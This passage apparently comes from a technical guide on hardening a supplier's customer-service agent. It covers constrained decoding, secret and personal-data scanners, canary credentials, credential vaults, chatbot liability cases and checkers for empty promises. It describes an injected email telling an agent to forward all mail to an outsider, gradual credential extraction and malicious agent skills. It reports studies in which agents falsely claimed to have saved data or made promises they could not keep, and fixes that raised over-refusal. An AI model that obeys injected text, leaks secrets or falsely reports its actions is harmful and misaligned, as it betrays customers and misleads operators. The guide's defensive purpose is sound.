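Nguyen and colleagues tested the argument on eleven open models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. Ten solved problems, and the eleventh extracted answers from the others' reasoning. One task was to join the last letters of four names. The table shows four of the models' accuracy on this task, first when they reasoned inside a JSON field, and then when they reasoned freely and wrote only the answer in JSON. Within each column, the prompt is the same with and without the mask.

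| Model | Reasoning inside JSON, without → with mask | Free reasoning first, without → with mask |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3-3B | 0.2% → 0.2% | 53.6% → 63.4% |
| Llama3-8B | 0% → 2.0% | 53.6% → 71.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.6% → 79.6% | 72.0% → 76.4% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 90.4% → 93.3% | 93.9% → 95.7% |

Tam and colleagues were right that reasoning inside JSON can make answers worse, at least for weaker models. But SmolLM3 scored 0.2% in JSON with or without the mask, so its failure must come from the prompt and the layout rather than the mask.

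Llama3-8B gained the most from restricting the answer's value, at 17.4 percentage points. The decoder required the answer to have exactly four letters, a rule Nguyen and colleagues call a validity constraint. Enforcing the JSON format alone gave Llama no gain. The four-letter rule helped because models sometimes reasoned correctly and then miscopied the result. In one case, a model listed the letters o, y, a and a but answered "oya". With four letters required, it wrote "oyaa".

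The supplier could do something similar by listing the customer's charges as the only allowed values of `charge_id`, so the agent couldn't name a charge that doesn't exist. The list would need a "none of these" option, or the agent would have to pick a real but wrong charge whenever the right one was missing. The software would also have to compile a new grammar for each customer.

The allowed values should match the prompt. In a test with film reviews, the prompt specified "Positive" or "Negative", but the mask allowed only substitutes such as "Good" and "Bad". The accuracy of four models fell by 5.6 to 9.2 points.

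Some of the other gains are less impressive than they look. Gemma2-9B's score on school maths problems rose from 0% to 86.7% when it reasoned inside JSON with the mask on. Without the mask, only 0.2% of its replies counted as readable, because the scoring rejected JSON inside a code fence or after an explanation. A more tolerant parser might have recovered many of the rejected answers. The schemas were also very simple, with one or two fields.

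### Two measurements that point the other way

*Token-Oriented Object Notation vs JSON* (Matveev, 2026) tested 21 models on writing four kinds of record, including an order and an invoice. Hermes-4-405B got 92.5% right at the first attempt in plain JSON, but only 35.0% with constrained decoding. The smaller Hermes-4-70B fell from 75.0% to 37.5%. Matveev suggests that the constraints pushed the models away from their natural wording.

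This was not typical. Scores for at least 14 of the 21 models changed by five points or less, and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B rose from 0% to 75%. There were only four tasks, so a model that always fails one loses 25 points. After up to three repairs, Hermes-4-405B reached 100% with constraints and stayed at 92.5% without them. Across all models, constrained decoding had higher final accuracy than plain JSON on each of the four tasks, although the paper's summary reports the reverse.

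The prompt was the same in both modes, so something else must explain the fall. Retries produced the correct records, so the mask cannot have excluded them. Lost reasoning is also an unlikely cause, because the plain JSON responses left little room for calculations. In that mode, Hermes-4-405B used 3,252 tokens for all four tasks, including the prompts, while a Qwen model that scored 100% in both modes used 2,772.

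The serving system is a more likely cause. Matveev used the `json_object` setting, which in OpenAI's interface is the older JSON mode. If the models' host treats it the same way, the mask enforced valid JSON but not the right fields. The host may also have changed something else when the setting was on. Matveev didn't run the models on a second system, so the cause remains unknown.

*The Constraint Tax* reports lower accuracy in models small enough to run on a phone or laptop. In its main test, three models each attempted 1,000 short puzzles. Enforcing a schema with room only for the answer raised the share of valid records from 61.5% to 100%, but the share of correct answers fell from 19.7% to 11.0%. Much of this loss depends on counting correct answers in invalid records, which the 19.7% includes. If only valid records count, as in the proof, the share falls from 12.0% to 11.0%, which is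 within the margin of error.

The paper's calendar test is harder to dismiss. Qwen2.5-1.5B turned 200 meeting requests into tool calls, and the share of correct calls fell from 91.5% when JSON was requested only in the prompt to 48.0% when the schema was enforced. Every call was valid in both modes, so broken JSON can't explain the difference. Of the 104 wrong calls under the schema, 102 were wrong only in the meeting's duration. For example, one request for a 30-minute meeting became a 180-minute booking.

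Masking alone should not do this, because the proof shows that accuracy can't fall if the prompt is the same and the decoder permits the model's own valid answers. At least one of those conditions probably failed. The prompts may have differed. The template printed in the paper doesn't list field names such as `duration_minutes`, yet all 200 calls in the prompt-only mode used them correctly, which suggests that this mode had further instructions. The field order may have differed too. The duration comes first in the request but after the date and start time in the schema. A decoder that enforces the schema's order would make the model write the fields in an order it might not have used otherwise, even though a validator would accept either order.

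The serving software can also affect accuracy. SmolLM2, one of the three models in the main test, became more accurate with the schema enforced, and its accuracy changed when the same test ran on a different serving program. The second program needed a patch before it could run the test.

Both sides agree that the model should reason first and that only the final record should be constrained. In a smaller test with four models, *The Constraint Tax* found that this gave 40.7% correct answers, compared with 26.8% for the answer-only schema. Anthropic's service works this way when Claude's thinking mode is on, because the grammar doesn't apply to the thinking. A field that asks for step-by-step reasoning is a poor substitute on that service because it may trigger a refusal.

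Anthropic also adds an instruction about the format to the prompt whenever a developer uses structured outputs. Because switching the feature on changes the prompt as well as the mask, the proof can't rule out a loss of answer quality. To check for one, the supplier would have to run its own cases with the feature on and off and compare the amounts and charge numbers.

### Structural and semantic errors by model size

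Constraints help more when the task is mainly to copy information into the right fields. Chavan gave five small models 14 tasks, such as reading a receipt or calling a function, and scored structure and content separately. The table compares ordinary decoding with XGrammar.

| Model | Parameters | Valid records | Content score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.6 billion | 92.9% → 100% | 0.871 → 0.943 |
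| Llama-3.2-1B | 1 billion | 78.6% → 100% | 0.771 → 0.986 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3 billion | 78.6% → 100% | 0.777 → 0.991 |
| Phi-4-mini | 3.8 billion | 92.9% → 100% | 0.929 → 1.000 |
| Qwen3-4B | 4 billion | 100% → 100% | 1.000 → 1.000 |

All the structural errors disappeared, and no model's content score fell. On the receipt task, two models had written prices as text, such as "$4.98". Once the decoder required a number, they wrote the correct prices.

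Other errors remained under constrained decoding. One task required two function calls, a web search and an email. Qwen3-0.6B made only the search, with or without constraints, and the schema accepted this because it required at least one call. Llama-3.2-1B made both calls under XGrammar, but the body of its email was "1. 2. 3. 4. 5." It still received full marks because the content score checked that the email had a body, but not whether the body made sense.

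The smallest model kept the largest gap, which Chavan takes as evidence that constraints don't remove the advantage of size. The direction is plausible, but each model did each task only once per decoding method and one task changes a score by seven percentage points, so the top three scores are too close to rank.

### Field names as instructions

A schema's field names can also change an answer. The decoder forces the model to write each name before its value, so the name becomes part of the text the model continues. Le (2026), in *Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding*, tested this on seven models. One version of the schema named the reasoning field `steps`, and the other named it `Solve the problem step by step, showing all reasoning and intermediate steps`. Both versions used constrained decoding and were otherwise identical.

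On school maths problems, the longer name raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 81.27% to 89.08% and lowered Llama-3.2-3B's from 60.50% to 48.45%. Five of the seven models improved and two got worse, all by more than chance would explain. On a harder set of maths problems, most of the changes could have been due to chance. Le didn't test the models without constraints, so the study can't show whether constraints help or harm overall. It shows that changing the wording while keeping the mask on can change accuracy by as much as many of the effects that other studies attribute to masking.

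Part of the harm may come from a mismatch between the field names in the prompt and the decoder. In the test that hurt Llama-3.2-3B, the prompt called a field `steps` while the decoder enforced the longer name. When the prompt used the longer name too, the model scored 68.46%, better than with `steps` in both places. Six of the seven models improved in this way, but Qwen2.5-3B got slightly worse.

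Renaming `reason` to `refund_reason` therefore changes the agent's instructions as well as the data format. The supplier should update the prompt to match and rerun its test cases before using the new schema.

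## Scanning outgoing messages for secrets and personal data

Schema validation can't catch an API key at the end of an email, so a program has to scan the message text. Scanners combine several kinds of detector, each of which makes different mistakes.

### Patterns for known key formats

Many services issue keys in a fixed format, so a scanner can search a message for text of that shape. Amazon's access keys start with one of eight prefixes, followed by 16 capital letters or digits. The security company Praetorian gives this pattern for them:

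```text
(AKIA|AGPA|AIDA|AROA|AIPA|ANPA|ANVA|ASIA)[A-Z0-9]{16}
```

If every key to the supplier's billing system is `EXAMPLE-` followed by eight hexadecimal digits, the pattern `EXAMPLE-[0-9a-f]{8}` will find the one in the email. A distinctive prefix also reduces false alarms. GitHub's *Authentication token format updates are generally available* (2021) introduced prefixes such as `ghp_` for keys to GitHub, a site that hosts software projects. GitHub expected the prefix alone to cut the false positive rate to 0.5%.

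Patterns can miss real keys because of the characters around them. *Boundary-Mutation Testing for Pattern-Based Secret Detection* (Mishra, 2026) tested 24 rules from Mishra's own open-source scanner. The test generated keys that fit each rule and placed them in ten ordinary contexts, such as a web address or a configuration file. The rules found more than 99.7% of the keys in each context, but only 52% when the key ended in a hyphen.

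The fault was in `\b`, which many patterns use to mark the edge of a word. It matches only where a letter, digit or underscore meets some other character, so the pattern fails when a key ends in a hyphen and a space follows. The last character of a key to SendGrid, an email service, is equally likely to be any of 64 characters, including the hyphen. The scanner would therefore miss one SendGrid key in 64 without any warning.

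Gitleaks, a popular scanner, had a different fault. It required one of a fixed list of characters after the key, so in some contexts it missed six of the nine key types it otherwise detected. These tests used program code, but in an email a full stop or a bracket may follow a key, so the supplier should test its rules on emails. It should also rerun every test after a repair, because Mishra's first fix for the hyphen problem broke two rules in a case they had handled correctly.

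### Checksums

Payment card numbers contain a check digit, which a scanner can test with the Luhn algorithm. The algorithm doubles every second digit from the right, subtracts 9 from any result above 9, and adds these results to the remaining digits. The number passes if the total is a multiple of 10. In the test number 4111 1111 1111 1111, the doubled digits add up to 22 and the others to 8, so the total is 30 and the number passes.

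One random number in ten also passes the card-number checksum, so a company with 16-digit order numbers will see false alarms unless the scanner also checks the card prefix. Longer checksums are much more reliable. The last six characters of a GitHub key are a checksum of the rest, and a random string almost never passes that check. The supplier's email contains no card number and its API keys have no checksum, so this detector finds nothing.

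### Entropy for random-looking strings

Some keys and most passwords have no fixed format, but many look random. Entropy measures this from how often each character appears in a string:

H = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

*p* is a character's share of the string, and the sum runs over the distinct characters. `EXAMPLE-7f3a91c0` has 16 characters. E appears twice and the other 14 characters appear once each, so H = 14 × (1/16) × 4 + (2/16) × 3 = 3.875 bits.

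The string scores above Gitleaks' cutoff of 3.5 for keys without a known format, so it would count as a possible secret by that test. *detect secrets* would miss it, because its default limit is 4.5 for base64 strings, which can mix letters, digits and a few symbols. No 16-character string can score above 4, since the highest possible score for *n* characters is log₂ *n*.

For the same reason, entropy is a poor test for short passwords. *Rare Not Random*, a post by the maintainer of the scanner Betterleaks, gives the example of `mcjrx4`, which scores 2.58. The word "refundable" in the supplier's email scores higher, at 3.12. On strings that patterns had already picked out of real software projects, the 3.5 cutoff had a precision of 21% and a detection rate of 70%.

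The post proposes counting tokens instead. A tokeniser, the program that splits text for a language model, cuts common words into a few long tokens and random strings into many short ones. Flagging strings with fewer than 2.5 characters per token raised precision to 57% and detection to 99%. The author chose the cutoff after looking at the same data, so both figures are probably somewhat too high. The method also misses passwords made of ordinary words, such as `password123`.

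### Fingerprints of the organisation's own secrets

An organisation knows its own secrets, so it can search for them directly. The supplier computes a fingerprint of each key, using a keyed hash that is impractical to reverse without the hash's own key. The scanner splits each message into strings, fingerprints them the same way, and looks for a match.

This detector would identify the key in the email with almost no risk of a false alarm, even if the key had no known format and low entropy. But the scanner has to separate the key from the surrounding text, because nothing will match if it fingerprints `api_key=EXAMPLE-7f3a91c0` as one string. The detector also misses partial copies and any secret the organisation hasn't registered, such as a password a customer typed into a complaint.

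### Models that find personal data

Names and addresses have no fixed format, so finding them usually takes a named-entity model, which labels the parts of a text by type. *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter* (de Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, 2026) describes one small enough to run on a laptop. The model reads the whole text at once and labels each token as part of a name, address, phone number, secret or other category, or as ordinary text.

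On a large set of invented documents, the filter had a precision of 94% and a detection rate (recall) of 98%. For secrets in program code, the figures were 75% and 97%. But the filter depends heavily on nearby words. In short test sentences, it found 92% of phone numbers when a phrase such as "my home landline number" came first, but only 32% when the number stood alone. For addresses, it found 41% with such a phrase and 21% without one.

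In the supplier's email, `api_key` should help the filter detect the secret, but the prefix `EXAMPLE` may make detection less likely because de Bourcy and colleagues trained the filter to ignore sample keys. The rest of the email contains no name, address or account number, so the filter should not flag it.

Results vary greatly between datasets. In *OpenAI Privacy Filter* (2026), a comparison across 32 datasets, the filter scored 0.855 on one set of structured, synthetic data and 0.559 on another. GPT-4o, a much larger general model, did better on medical, legal and financial text. *GLiNER2-PII* (2026) reports that OpenAI's filter found 64 to 67% of the personal data in legal and medical text, with a precision of only 25 to 27%. The paper's own model found 68 to 72%.

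Older tools can do worse. In *PIIBench* (2026), Microsoft's Presidio, which relies largely on patterns, had a precision of 15% and a detection rate of 13%. The test counts a find only if its start, end and type are exactly right, so some of the errors it counts might not matter in practice. Presidio also found none of the 23 card numbers, possibly because invented card numbers often fail the Luhn checksum.

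Some of the disagreement is about what counts as personal data. On a set of legal questions and medical consultations, de Bourcy and colleagues measured a precision of 41%, partly because the dataset counts data about the person asking but not about anyone else they mention. After further training on a tenth of the dataset's training examples, the model reached 96% on both precision and detection. The supplier would need to test any such model on its own emails, and perhaps train it on them.

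### How accurate secret scanners are on free text

Researchers usually test secret scanners on code. In *IssueGuard*, Rahman, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) instead used issue reports, which describe software problems and, like the supplier's email, mix ordinary sentences with pasted logs. Their tool finds possible secrets with 761 patterns, and then a small language model classifies each one as real or not using the 200 characters around it.

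| Scanner | Precision | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Patterns alone | 6.8% | 100% |
| Gitleaks | 49.1% | 90.2% |
| TruffleHog | 55.4% | 93.9% |
| Patterns plus the small model | 92.5% | 92.9% |

The 100% is misleading because the researchers built the dataset with the same 761 patterns, so it can't contain a secret that those patterns miss. All four detection rates are probably too high for the same reason. On reports from 178 other software projects, the tool's precision fell to 51% and its detection rate to 87%. Keys are likely to be even rarer in customer emails, which would lower precision further.

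Even so, the tool may be more reliable than a careful reader. Of 50 people who checked their own reports by hand after being told to look for secrets, 66% still submitted a report containing one. The tool took about 0.2 seconds, fast enough to run before every email.

False alarms are also common in code. *Argus* (2025) counted 370 from TruffleHog and 635 from Gitleaks in ten popular projects. Mishra's scanner raised ten alarms in 292,527 lines of real code, and all ten were false. These results don't establish which scanner is best. Mishra compared three scanners on 400 generated keys, but the keys were of only ten types, and each scanner found either every key of a type or none. The test therefore gave ten independent results, too few to show a significant difference.

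A second check by a language model can remove many false alarms. GitHub's *Making secret scanning more trustworthy* describes a model that checks how the code uses a suspicious string, such as whether it ends up in a login request. It removed 76% of the false alarms that customers had confirmed. GitHub says detection stayed strong but gives no figure for real secrets that the model wrongly dismissed.

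### The recipient and the data's owner

A scanner can block an email that contains an API key without checking the recipient. For personal data, the recipient matters, because a supplier may send a customer's home address to that customer but to nobody else. A scanner that checks only the text will either flag every email that contains an address or let through one that goes to the wrong person.

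The scan therefore needs the recipient, the destination and the data's owner as well as the text. When the supplier's program finds an address in an email, it can look up the owner. If the address belongs to account A-20417 and the email is going to the email address registered for that account, the email can go. If the owner is someone else, or the program can't find an owner, the email should wait.

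*AgentPrivArena* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) tested whether this context helps. Five models carried out 389 tasks using working email, chat and other services filled with invented data. A separate model, GPT-5.4, listed the personal facts each agent had read, along with each fact's sender, intended recipient, subject, type and sharing conditions. Before an agent sent anything, GPT-5.4 decided whether to let each fact through, make it vaguer or block it. Wang and Zhang tried three rules for that decision.

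| Condition | Tasks with a leak | Helpfulness (0 to 3) |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 46.8% | 2.60 |
| A general privacy instruction to the agent | 43.0% | 2.64 |
| Check: does this identify someone other than the user? | 26.5% | 2.55 |
| Check: does the task need this fact? | 19.7% | 2.59 |
| Check: is it appropriate to share this with this recipient, for this purpose? | 17.8% | 2.59 |

The recipient-aware rule did best for all five models, though asking whether the task needed the fact did almost as well. How the rule was applied mattered more than its wording. When the researchers put the same three rules in the agents' instructions and left out the check, the average leak rate was 40.7%. *Capable but Careless* (2026) includes such an instruction, telling the agent to consider who will read its output before writing it. This may help, but Wang and Zhang's results suggest it can't replace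 a check.

The check still let through a leak in more than one task in six. GPT-5.4 had listed only 70.5% of the protected facts that the agents saw, and it couldn't decide about the rest. The average helpfulness score also hides some bad cases, including a message that had become so vague it answered nothing. Language models judged what counted as a leak, and no person has checked their verdicts. The models agreed least often on the recipient-aware condition, so its small lead over the second-best rule is uncertain.

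#### Allowlists of destinations

An allowlist specifies where an agent may send data, and the program blocks all other destinations. For the supplier's refund emails, the list could contain only the logged-in customer's registered address. The program should take that address from the account, not from the agent. For web requests, the list would include the billing system and a few other services.

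Where no fixed list is possible, the program can check where the address came from. In an example from *Agent-Sentry* (2026), a user asks an agent to forward certain emails to a colleague, and one of the emails contains an instruction to forward everything to an outside address. The check blocks the message because that address came only from text the agent had retrieved and conflicts with the user's request.

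An allowlist of recipients doesn't make the content safe. A message to the right customer can still contain another customer's address. More people can also see a message than its destination suggests. For example, everyone invited to a meeting can read the calendar entry, including people outside the company.

### Scanning every route out

Data can leave through tool calls as well as through the visible reply. When the supplier's agent sends email through a tool, the program should scan every argument of the tool call, including the subject line and the recipient field, just before the tool runs. It should scan full web addresses as well as their link text, because an address can contain a key or an account number. It should also extract and scan the text of any attachments.

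Logs and stored memories need scanning too, since the supplier's agent picked up the key from a log. For all these routes, AWS's *AGENTSEC08-BP02 Output filtering for sensitive information* recommends masking most personal data and blocking credentials. It warns that Amazon's memory service removes personal data from long-term records by default but keeps the original text in short-term ones. AWS also advises recording the type of data, the action and the destination each time the filter finds something. A sudden rise in these findings may mean that someone is trying to extract data through the agent. The record should not include the secret, because the record could leak too.

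### Canary credentials and running totals

Text scanners can miss deliberately disguised data. *Caught in the Act(ivation)* (Chauhan and Revankar, 2026) tested two further defences against attackers who try to make an agent reveal credentials.

The first is a canary, a fake credential that the operator plants where the agent can read it. Nothing uses the canary, so if it appears in an output, something has gone wrong. The fakes have to look real, and the researchers generated them from the character patterns of each type of key. If the agent can see *m* real credentials and *k* canaries, and an attacker takes one at random, the chance of catching the theft is

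*k* / (*m* + *k*) × (1 − *β*),

where *β* is the chance that the scanner misses a canary in the output. In the study, *β* was about 1%. With one real key and four canaries, the operator would catch 79% of such thefts. The formula assumes that the attacker can't tell them apart. If a label in the text identifies the real key, the canaries are useless.

In tests with single-message attacks, a scan for canaries caught only 30% of the attacks, although it raised no false alarms. A canary also does little against accidents like the supplier's. The agent copied one particular line from a log, so a fake key elsewhere would not have appeared in the email.

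The second defence keeps a running total to catch secrets that leak a little at a time. A trained model compares each reply with the real secret and 16 decoys. The more clearly the reply points to the real secret, the higher the reply scores, up to log₂ 17, or about 4.1 bits. The program adds up the scores and blocks the reply when the total reaches a limit, which was 10 bits in the main test. Reaching 10 bits takes at least three replies, so another check has to catch a secret that leaks in a single reply.

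Chauhan and Revankar tested this on 50 invented conversations of 20 turns each, with four to eight attempts to extract part of a secret.

| Method | Conversations detected |
|---|---|
| Search for the secret's text in each reply | 0% |
| Canaries | 6% |
| Llama Guard, a general safety classifier, on each reply | 12% |
| Running total | 90% |

The running total blocked no harmless conversations, but the test was small and the researchers wrote it themselves. Some information had already leaked by the time the total reached its limit. If the scores were exact, 10 bits would narrow the roughly 4.3 billion possible values of the supplier's eight-digit key to about 4 million. The scores are only estimates, so the true leak could be larger. The method missed conversations that ended before the total reached the limit, and the total restarts from zero in each new conversation unless an operator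 saves it. The prototype also didn't scan tool arguments, which the researchers call a severe blind spot.

### Keeping credentials out of the model's context

An agent can't leak a key it has never seen, but keys often reach agents by accident. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined 17,022 skills from a public marketplace. A skill is a package of instructions and code that gives an agent a new ability. The researchers searched for suspicious code and text, ran the candidates with fake credentials, and reviewed the results by hand. They found 1,708 problems in 520 skills, or 3.1% of the sample. Carelessness caused the problems in 437 of these skills, and the other 83 were malicious.

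Debug messages caused 73.5% of the problems in the careless skills. Programmers often print values while testing their code and forget to remove the print statements. In an ordinary program, the printed text might appear only on the programmer's own screen, but agent software usually feeds it back to the model, which may then repeat a printed key. One skill for Google's office software printed the user's login tokens this way. Code scanners alone would miss most of these cases, since 76.3% of the affected skills leaked through a combination of code and written instructions.

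A credential vault keeps the key away from the model. The agent asks for a connection by name, such as "billing", and a separate program adds the key to the outgoing request only if the request is going to the address registered for that connection. The agent can therefore use the key but can't read it or send it elsewhere.

In *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026) tested an API key vault made by their own company, Corvic AI, in September 2026. Code running in the agent's environment successfully made an authenticated request to GitHub but could not find the key in its environment variables, the request it had prepared, or 12 common locations for credential files. Three websites that send back whatever they receive did not receive a key. All 16 security tests had the expected result.

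This is useful evidence that the design works, but 16 tests by the vendor can't show how often it fails. They didn't cover redirects, for example, where a trusted address passes the request on to another. One connection leaked no key but failed, leaving the agent unable to do its job, because the vault put the key in the request's header and the service required it in the web address.

A vault also doesn't limit what the agent can do with a key. If the key allows refunds of any size, a manipulated agent can still issue them, so the supplier needs a key with narrow permissions and the business rules described earlier. A vault might not have prevented the leak in the email either, because the billing system still receives the key. If that system writes the full request to a log that the agent can read, the key is back in the model's context. Kenney and colleagues therefore recommend removing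 credentials from logs as well.

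## Promises the agent cannot or may not make

With the API key removed, the supplier's email still reports a refund, promises a phone call and states a policy. A secret scanner would pass all three sentences even if none of them were true. The sentences can have four different faults, and each fault needs its own test.

| Fault | Where it could occur in the email | What settles it |
|---|---|---|
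| Empty commitment: nothing in the system can carry out the promise | "A colleague will call you tomorrow", if the agent has no way to pass work to staff | The agent's tools |
| Unanchored commitment: the agent could arrange it but made no tool call | The same sentence, if the agent has a ticket tool and didn't use it | The tool calls in this conversation |
| False action claim: the agent reports something that hasn't happened | "We have issued your refund of £84", if the payment system rejected the record | The result of the refund call |
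| Unauthorised statement: the company never allowed the offer or policy | "Double charges are refundable for 12 months", if the real limit is six | The company's policy and the agent's limits |

The agent produced only a refund record and an email, so its promise of a call is faulty whichever tools it has. The other two sentences may be fine. An agent can also keep a promise it had no right to make, for instance by paying a £200 credit that it wasn't allowed to offer.

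### Legal responsibility for what an agent writes

The best-known case is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), decided by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares after a death in the family. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt bought two tickets and applied in time, but the airline refused because its policy excluded applications after travel. The chatbot's reply had linked to a page with the correct policy.

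Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal read this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and called it "a remarkable submission". It held that the chatbot was part of the website, that the airline was responsible for everything on the site, and that customers had no reason to check one part against another. It ordered Air Canada to pay C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees, for a total of C$812.02. The damages were the difference between what Moffatt paid and the reduced fare, so in money terms the airline had to honour the chatbot's statement.

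The decision is more limited than its fame suggests. It comes from a small-claims tribunal and doesn't bind other courts. Air Canada gave no information about how the chatbot worked and never submitted the contract terms it relied on, so a company that provided both might do better. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, a message to other legal scholars, Hedley (2024) called it a "low-level decision" with a rather superficial analysis. The tribunal also based its ruling on negligent misrepresentation, which depends on whether the company took reasonable care, so a company that could show it had checked its chatbot's replies would have an argument that Air Canada lacked.

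On 28 May 2026, LG München I (2026), a regional court in Munich, barred Google from repeating a list of statements about two publishing companies. Someone had searched for a company's name with the German word for "scam", a search that Google's autocomplete suggested. Google's AI Overview, a generated summary shown with the search results, answered yes and described the supposed scam. It also linked the publishers to other firms, though none of the cited pages did.

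The court treated the overview as Google's own statement because the overview's wording and structure were its own and it went beyond its sources. Google therefore couldn't rely on the protection that EU law gives to companies hosting other people's content. The court also rejected Google's argument that users could check the links themselves, and noted that Google could have compared the overview with the linked pages.

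This ruling is limited too. It is an interim injunction from a court of first instance, and Google said it would appeal, according to Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026). It concerns false statements that damage a company's reputation rather than promises to customers, and it orders Google to stop but not to pay damages. Such an order doesn't require fault, so careful checking would not have been a defence. Because the publishers had already complained, the court left open whether the duty to check begins only after a complaint. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, considers the falsehood ordinary but the theory of liability unusual.

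Both decisions rejected the defence that the reader could have found the truth elsewhere, so the supplier shouldn't count on a link to its terms and conditions for protection. However, neither decision makes every sentence from an agent a binding contract.

### When a promise is empty

Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Commitments*, studied promises about what happens after the agent's turn ends. A turn is everything the agent does between receiving a message and handing control back. They write a commitment as

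*c* = ⟨*x*, *y*, *φ*, *α*, *ρ*, *δ*⟩,

which means that *x* owes *y* the action *α* once the condition *φ* holds, within the time window *δ*, unless *ρ* releases *x* from it. In the supplier's email, *y* is the customer, *α* is the phone call and *δ* is tomorrow. The commitment is feasible if the agent's tools and runtime allow some course of events in which *α* happens in time. Otherwise it is empty.

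A promise can be empty because the agent has no tool for the action, as when an agent without email says "I'll email you the summary" (a capability failure). It can be empty because the agent won't be running at the promised time, as when a chatbot that runs only when the user writes says "I'll remind you tomorrow" (a temporal failure). It can also be empty because someone else has to act and the agent can't ask them to, as with the promised call from a colleague (an agentive failure).

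A program can catch an empty promise, one the agent has no means to keep, before the message goes out, using only the reply and a description of the agent's tools. It can't catch a broken promise until later, when the agent has failed to do what it said.

### How the checker works

The checker that Tang and colleagues built combines language models with fixed rules:

1. A language model, the detector, reads the user's message and the agent's whole turn, including tool calls. It extracts each promise and records who must act, what triggers the action, and what abilities it requires, such as running later or reaching a human.
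2. Fixed rules compare those requirements with the agent's setup and decide whether the promise is feasible. Another model call decides only if the detector's confidence is below 0.5 or the required ability fits no category.
3. For a feasible promise, the program looks for a call to a suitable tool in the same turn.
4. A second prompt asks five yes-or-no questions about the reply, including whether it claims an action that no tool performed and whether it declines the request.
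5. Ordinary code turns the answers into one label for the reply.

The detector has no information about the agent's tools, so it extracts the same promises whatever the agent can do. The table gives the rules for the second and third steps.

| What the promise needs | Tools that can back it | Failure if the agent lacks them |
|---|---|---|
| Another message from the user | None needed | None |
| Acting or notifying at a later time | Scheduler or reminder | Temporal |
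| Reacting to an outside event | Scheduler | Temporal |
| Remembering in a later conversation | Memory | Capability |
| Action by another person | Ticket or escalation to staff | Agentive |
| Email, text message, phone or file | None in the study's setups | Capability |

The detector ignores text that the agent writes on the user's behalf, such as a draft email, because the agent isn't the one making the promise. The supplier's agent sends its own email through a tool, so the supplier's program would need to present the email's body to the detector as the agent's reply. Otherwise, the detector may skip it as a draft.

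The third step also checks only whether the agent called a suitable tool, not what the agent requested with it. A ticket requesting a meter reading next month would count as support for a promise of a phone call tomorrow. The study's ticket tool has fields for the requested action and the due date, so the supplier could compare both with the promise.

### How often models make such promises

Tang and colleagues tested the checker on 293 requests that invite a promise: 93 for reminders and 50 each for monitoring something, arranging a callback, delivering something later, and remembering something for next time. Four open models with 8 to 14 billion parameters answered each request in five setups. The first had no tools, the second had basic ones such as a clock and a document search, and the other three each added one ability to that basic set. The models played two roles, a general assistant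 and a support agent for an energy company.

A reply failed if it contained an empty promise, an unanchored promise or a false action claim. The table shows the general assistant's failures when its prompt had no information about what it could do between messages.

| Setup | Replies that failed |
|---|---|
| No tools | 45.9% |
| Basic tools | 32.8% |
| Basic tools and a scheduler | 14.8% |
| Basic tools and memory | 28.8% |
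| Basic tools and staff tickets | 23.7% |

The 45.9% consists of 37.2% of replies with empty promises and 8.7% with false action claims. GPT-6.1 Sol, a much stronger model, failed in only 4.4% of its replies in the same setup. It usually told the user that it couldn't do what they asked. It also judged all the replies, including its own, but that probably doesn't explain such a large gap.

The failure rate varies widely with the source of the requests. Tang and colleagues wrote 153 of the 293 requests from templates because people rarely ask chatbots to act later, and none of the candidates from public chat logs passed review. Across both roles, models without tools failed on 51.7% of the template requests, 26.2% of those adapted from voice-assistant commands and 12.0% of those from customer-support data. The customer-support figure is probably the best guide for the supplier, although it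 is based on only 26 requests.

Without tools, the support agent had a failure rate of 30.6%, lower than the general assistant's. But 27.3% of its promises were that a colleague or team would act, compared with 1.3% of the general assistant's. Once the support agent could create tickets, these promises were no longer empty. An energy supplier that wants its agent to offer callbacks should give it a ticket tool.

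Having the tool doesn't guarantee that the agent uses it. In the scheduler setup, the agent made no call for 7.6% of the promises that needed one, excluding replies that mainly asked for a missing detail such as the time. False reports were more common in the memory setup, where in 10.4% of replies the agent said it had saved a preference but wrote nothing to memory. Llama 3.1 8B wrote to memory in 62.8% of its replies and made false claims in 2.0%. The other three models wrote to memory in fewer than 20% and made false claims in 10.9% to 15.7%, so they seem to claim they saved a preference instead of saving it.

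### Three fixes and what they cost

The simplest fix adds a few facts to the prompt, for example that the agent runs only when the user writes and can't contact anyone. The second also adds instructions, telling the agent to call the right tool now or admit that it can't help. The researchers call this second version a capability card. The third runs the checker on each finished reply and asks the same model to rewrite any reply that fails.

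Each fix can also make an agent too cautious. Over-refusal is the share of requests the agent could have served but declined. Without tools the agent can't serve any of these requests, so over-refusal appears only in the setups with more tools. The table compares the fixes for the four small models, and the last column shows the change in percentage points.

| Fix | Failures, no tools | Failures, with scheduler | Over-refusal, with scheduler |
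|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.9% | 14.8% | – |
| Facts in the prompt | 25.0% | 14.7% | +1.9 |
| Capability card | 5.3% | 10.4% | +8.8 |
| Check and rewrite | 3.4% | 2.3% | +0.8 |

The facts helped only when the agent had no way to do what the user asked. They described what the agent couldn't do but didn't prompt it to use the scheduler. The card included an instruction to use the scheduler, but the share of unanchored promises hardly changed, and over-refusal more than doubled from about 7%, as models refused to set reminders they could have set.

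Checking and rewriting did best in both setups, though in the memory setup it raised over-refusal by 5.0 points. Its lead is probably somewhat exaggerated because the same checker scored the rewritten replies, so any fault the checker misses counts as a success. The rewrite also leaves the tool calls unchanged, so a customer who asked for a reminder is truthfully told that the agent hasn't set one, even though the scheduler was available. If the supplier's agent promises a call without creating a ticket, it would be better to have the agent create the ticket and then check the email again, which none of the three fixes does.

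### The checker's own errors

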